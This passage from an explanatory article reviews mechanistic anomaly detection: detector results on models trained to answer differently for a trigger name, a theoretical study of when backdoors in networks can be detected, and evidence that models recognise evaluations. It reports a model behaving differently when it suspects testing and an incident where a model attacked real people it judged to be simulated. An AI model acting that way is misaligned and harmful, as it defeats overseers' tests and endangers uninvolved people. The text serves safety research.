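| Science | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The "best" columns overstate how well the detectors would work in practice, because choosing the best one requires knowing which questions were anomalous. The detectors did badly on hemisphere and science questions, but Llama had not learned to answer those differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. They also did badly on population and sentiment questions, which it had learned to answer differently.

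Harmless novelty may explain why detection failed on the science questions. By accident, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so Alice's normal answers in the test were unlike those the detector had learned from. However, Mistral's population questions had a similar imbalance, and the best detector still scored 0.99 on them.

Using several detectors together does not help much, because most of those based on activations succeed and fail on the same tasks. Detectors that estimate how much each component affects the answer were more independent, but combining them with the others did not improve the results. Johnston and colleagues think such methods might already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but not where a single missed anomaly would be disastrous.

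EleutherAI's best detector for single prompts was about as good on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.87) as on those where they differ (0.86). It can therefore flag a right answer that comes from a faulty method, which is one thing Christiano's idea requires, though it may be responding to a "Bob-like" name rather than to the method. These detectors all measure whether the model's activations are unusual, and none explains why it gives its normal answers, so their failures are weak evidence of what a real explanation could achieve.

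### What finished weights can hide

A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model behave differently on a secret trigger. Christiano wrote in 2022 that any successful form of mechanistic anomaly detection should recognise a trigger when it appears. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to study when this is possible.

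1. The attacker chooses an input distribution $D$ and a function $f$ that answers 0 or 1.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $D$.
3. The attacker produces a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$ but disagrees with it on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

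The defender can read the whole function, as someone with a network's weights can. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it might start with a function that already contained a backdoor and remove it, and the defender could not distinguish this from inserting one.

The success of a defender with unlimited computing power depends on the VC dimension $d$ of the family of functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the family can produce every possible pattern of answers. The best defender fails with probability of order $d\epsilon$. If $d$ is 1,000 and $\epsilon$ is one in a million, that is 0.1%, up to a constant factor. The defender takes a small sample of the function's answers, learns a new function from them, and compares the two on the suspicious input. The sample will probably miss the rare inputs where the backdoor matters, so the new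 function should behave like the original did before the backdoor was added. Repeating this and taking a majority vote makes the result reliable.

Learning can take far too long, however. Christiano and colleagues prove that if a family of functions can be learned efficiently, it can also be defended efficiently. But they also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that every efficient defender does no noticeably better than guessing on at least some of the functions that reasonably small networks of logic gates can compute. The proof relies on obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that, if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, no efficient reader can tell which one was scrambled. A function with a backdoor gives a different output on the trigger, but they prove that a second cryptographic tool can hide that difference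 too. A defender may therefore have the complete weights and the trigger and still be unable to tell that the function has a backdoor.

This rules out an efficient method that works on the finished weights of every possible network. It does not show that ordinary training produces anything hidden in this way, and some families of functions are easy to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives the answer at the end of the branch it follows. If all inputs are equally likely, a branch with 30 tests applies to about one input in a billion. A backdoor that changes very few answers has to involve such a long branch, and random inputs rarely reach one in a tree of moderate size. The defender can count the tests on an input's branch, which takes no more time than running the tree once. This defence uses the structure of the function and no samples, so it is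 a small example of what ARC hopes to do for neural networks.

ARC proposes to deal with obfuscation in networks by monitoring training. Even if nobody could extract a mechanism from the finished weights, it might be possible to record each piece of structure as training adds it. Each fact the model learned would also be added to the explanation, so the model could not base a harmful plan on knowledge that the explanation lacked. Winer accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is honest by design. The approach also requires access to the whole training run, which someone who downloads a finished model does not have.

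### Tests as a separate distribution

Trusted examples often come from tests, and recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to its report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If ordinary use resembled only the other 4%, inputs of that kind would be 25 times as likely in use as in testing. By the general transfer bound, a description that fails on 0.1% of test inputs could then fail on 2.5% of inputs in use. This is a favourable case, because it assumes that some of the tests resemble ordinary use.

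In nearly all of an anomaly detector's trusted examples, the model would suspect that it was being tested. If that suspicion is part of why the model behaves well, the detector should flag cases where it is missing. If the suspicion doesn't affect the model's behaviour, flagging those cases would cause constant false alarms.

There is some evidence that a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during automated audits and found that in 43% of transcripts, this belief was connected to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

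A model can also treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's security evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The belief that a situation is simulated may therefore not cause the behaviour, even when the model gives that belief as its reason. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
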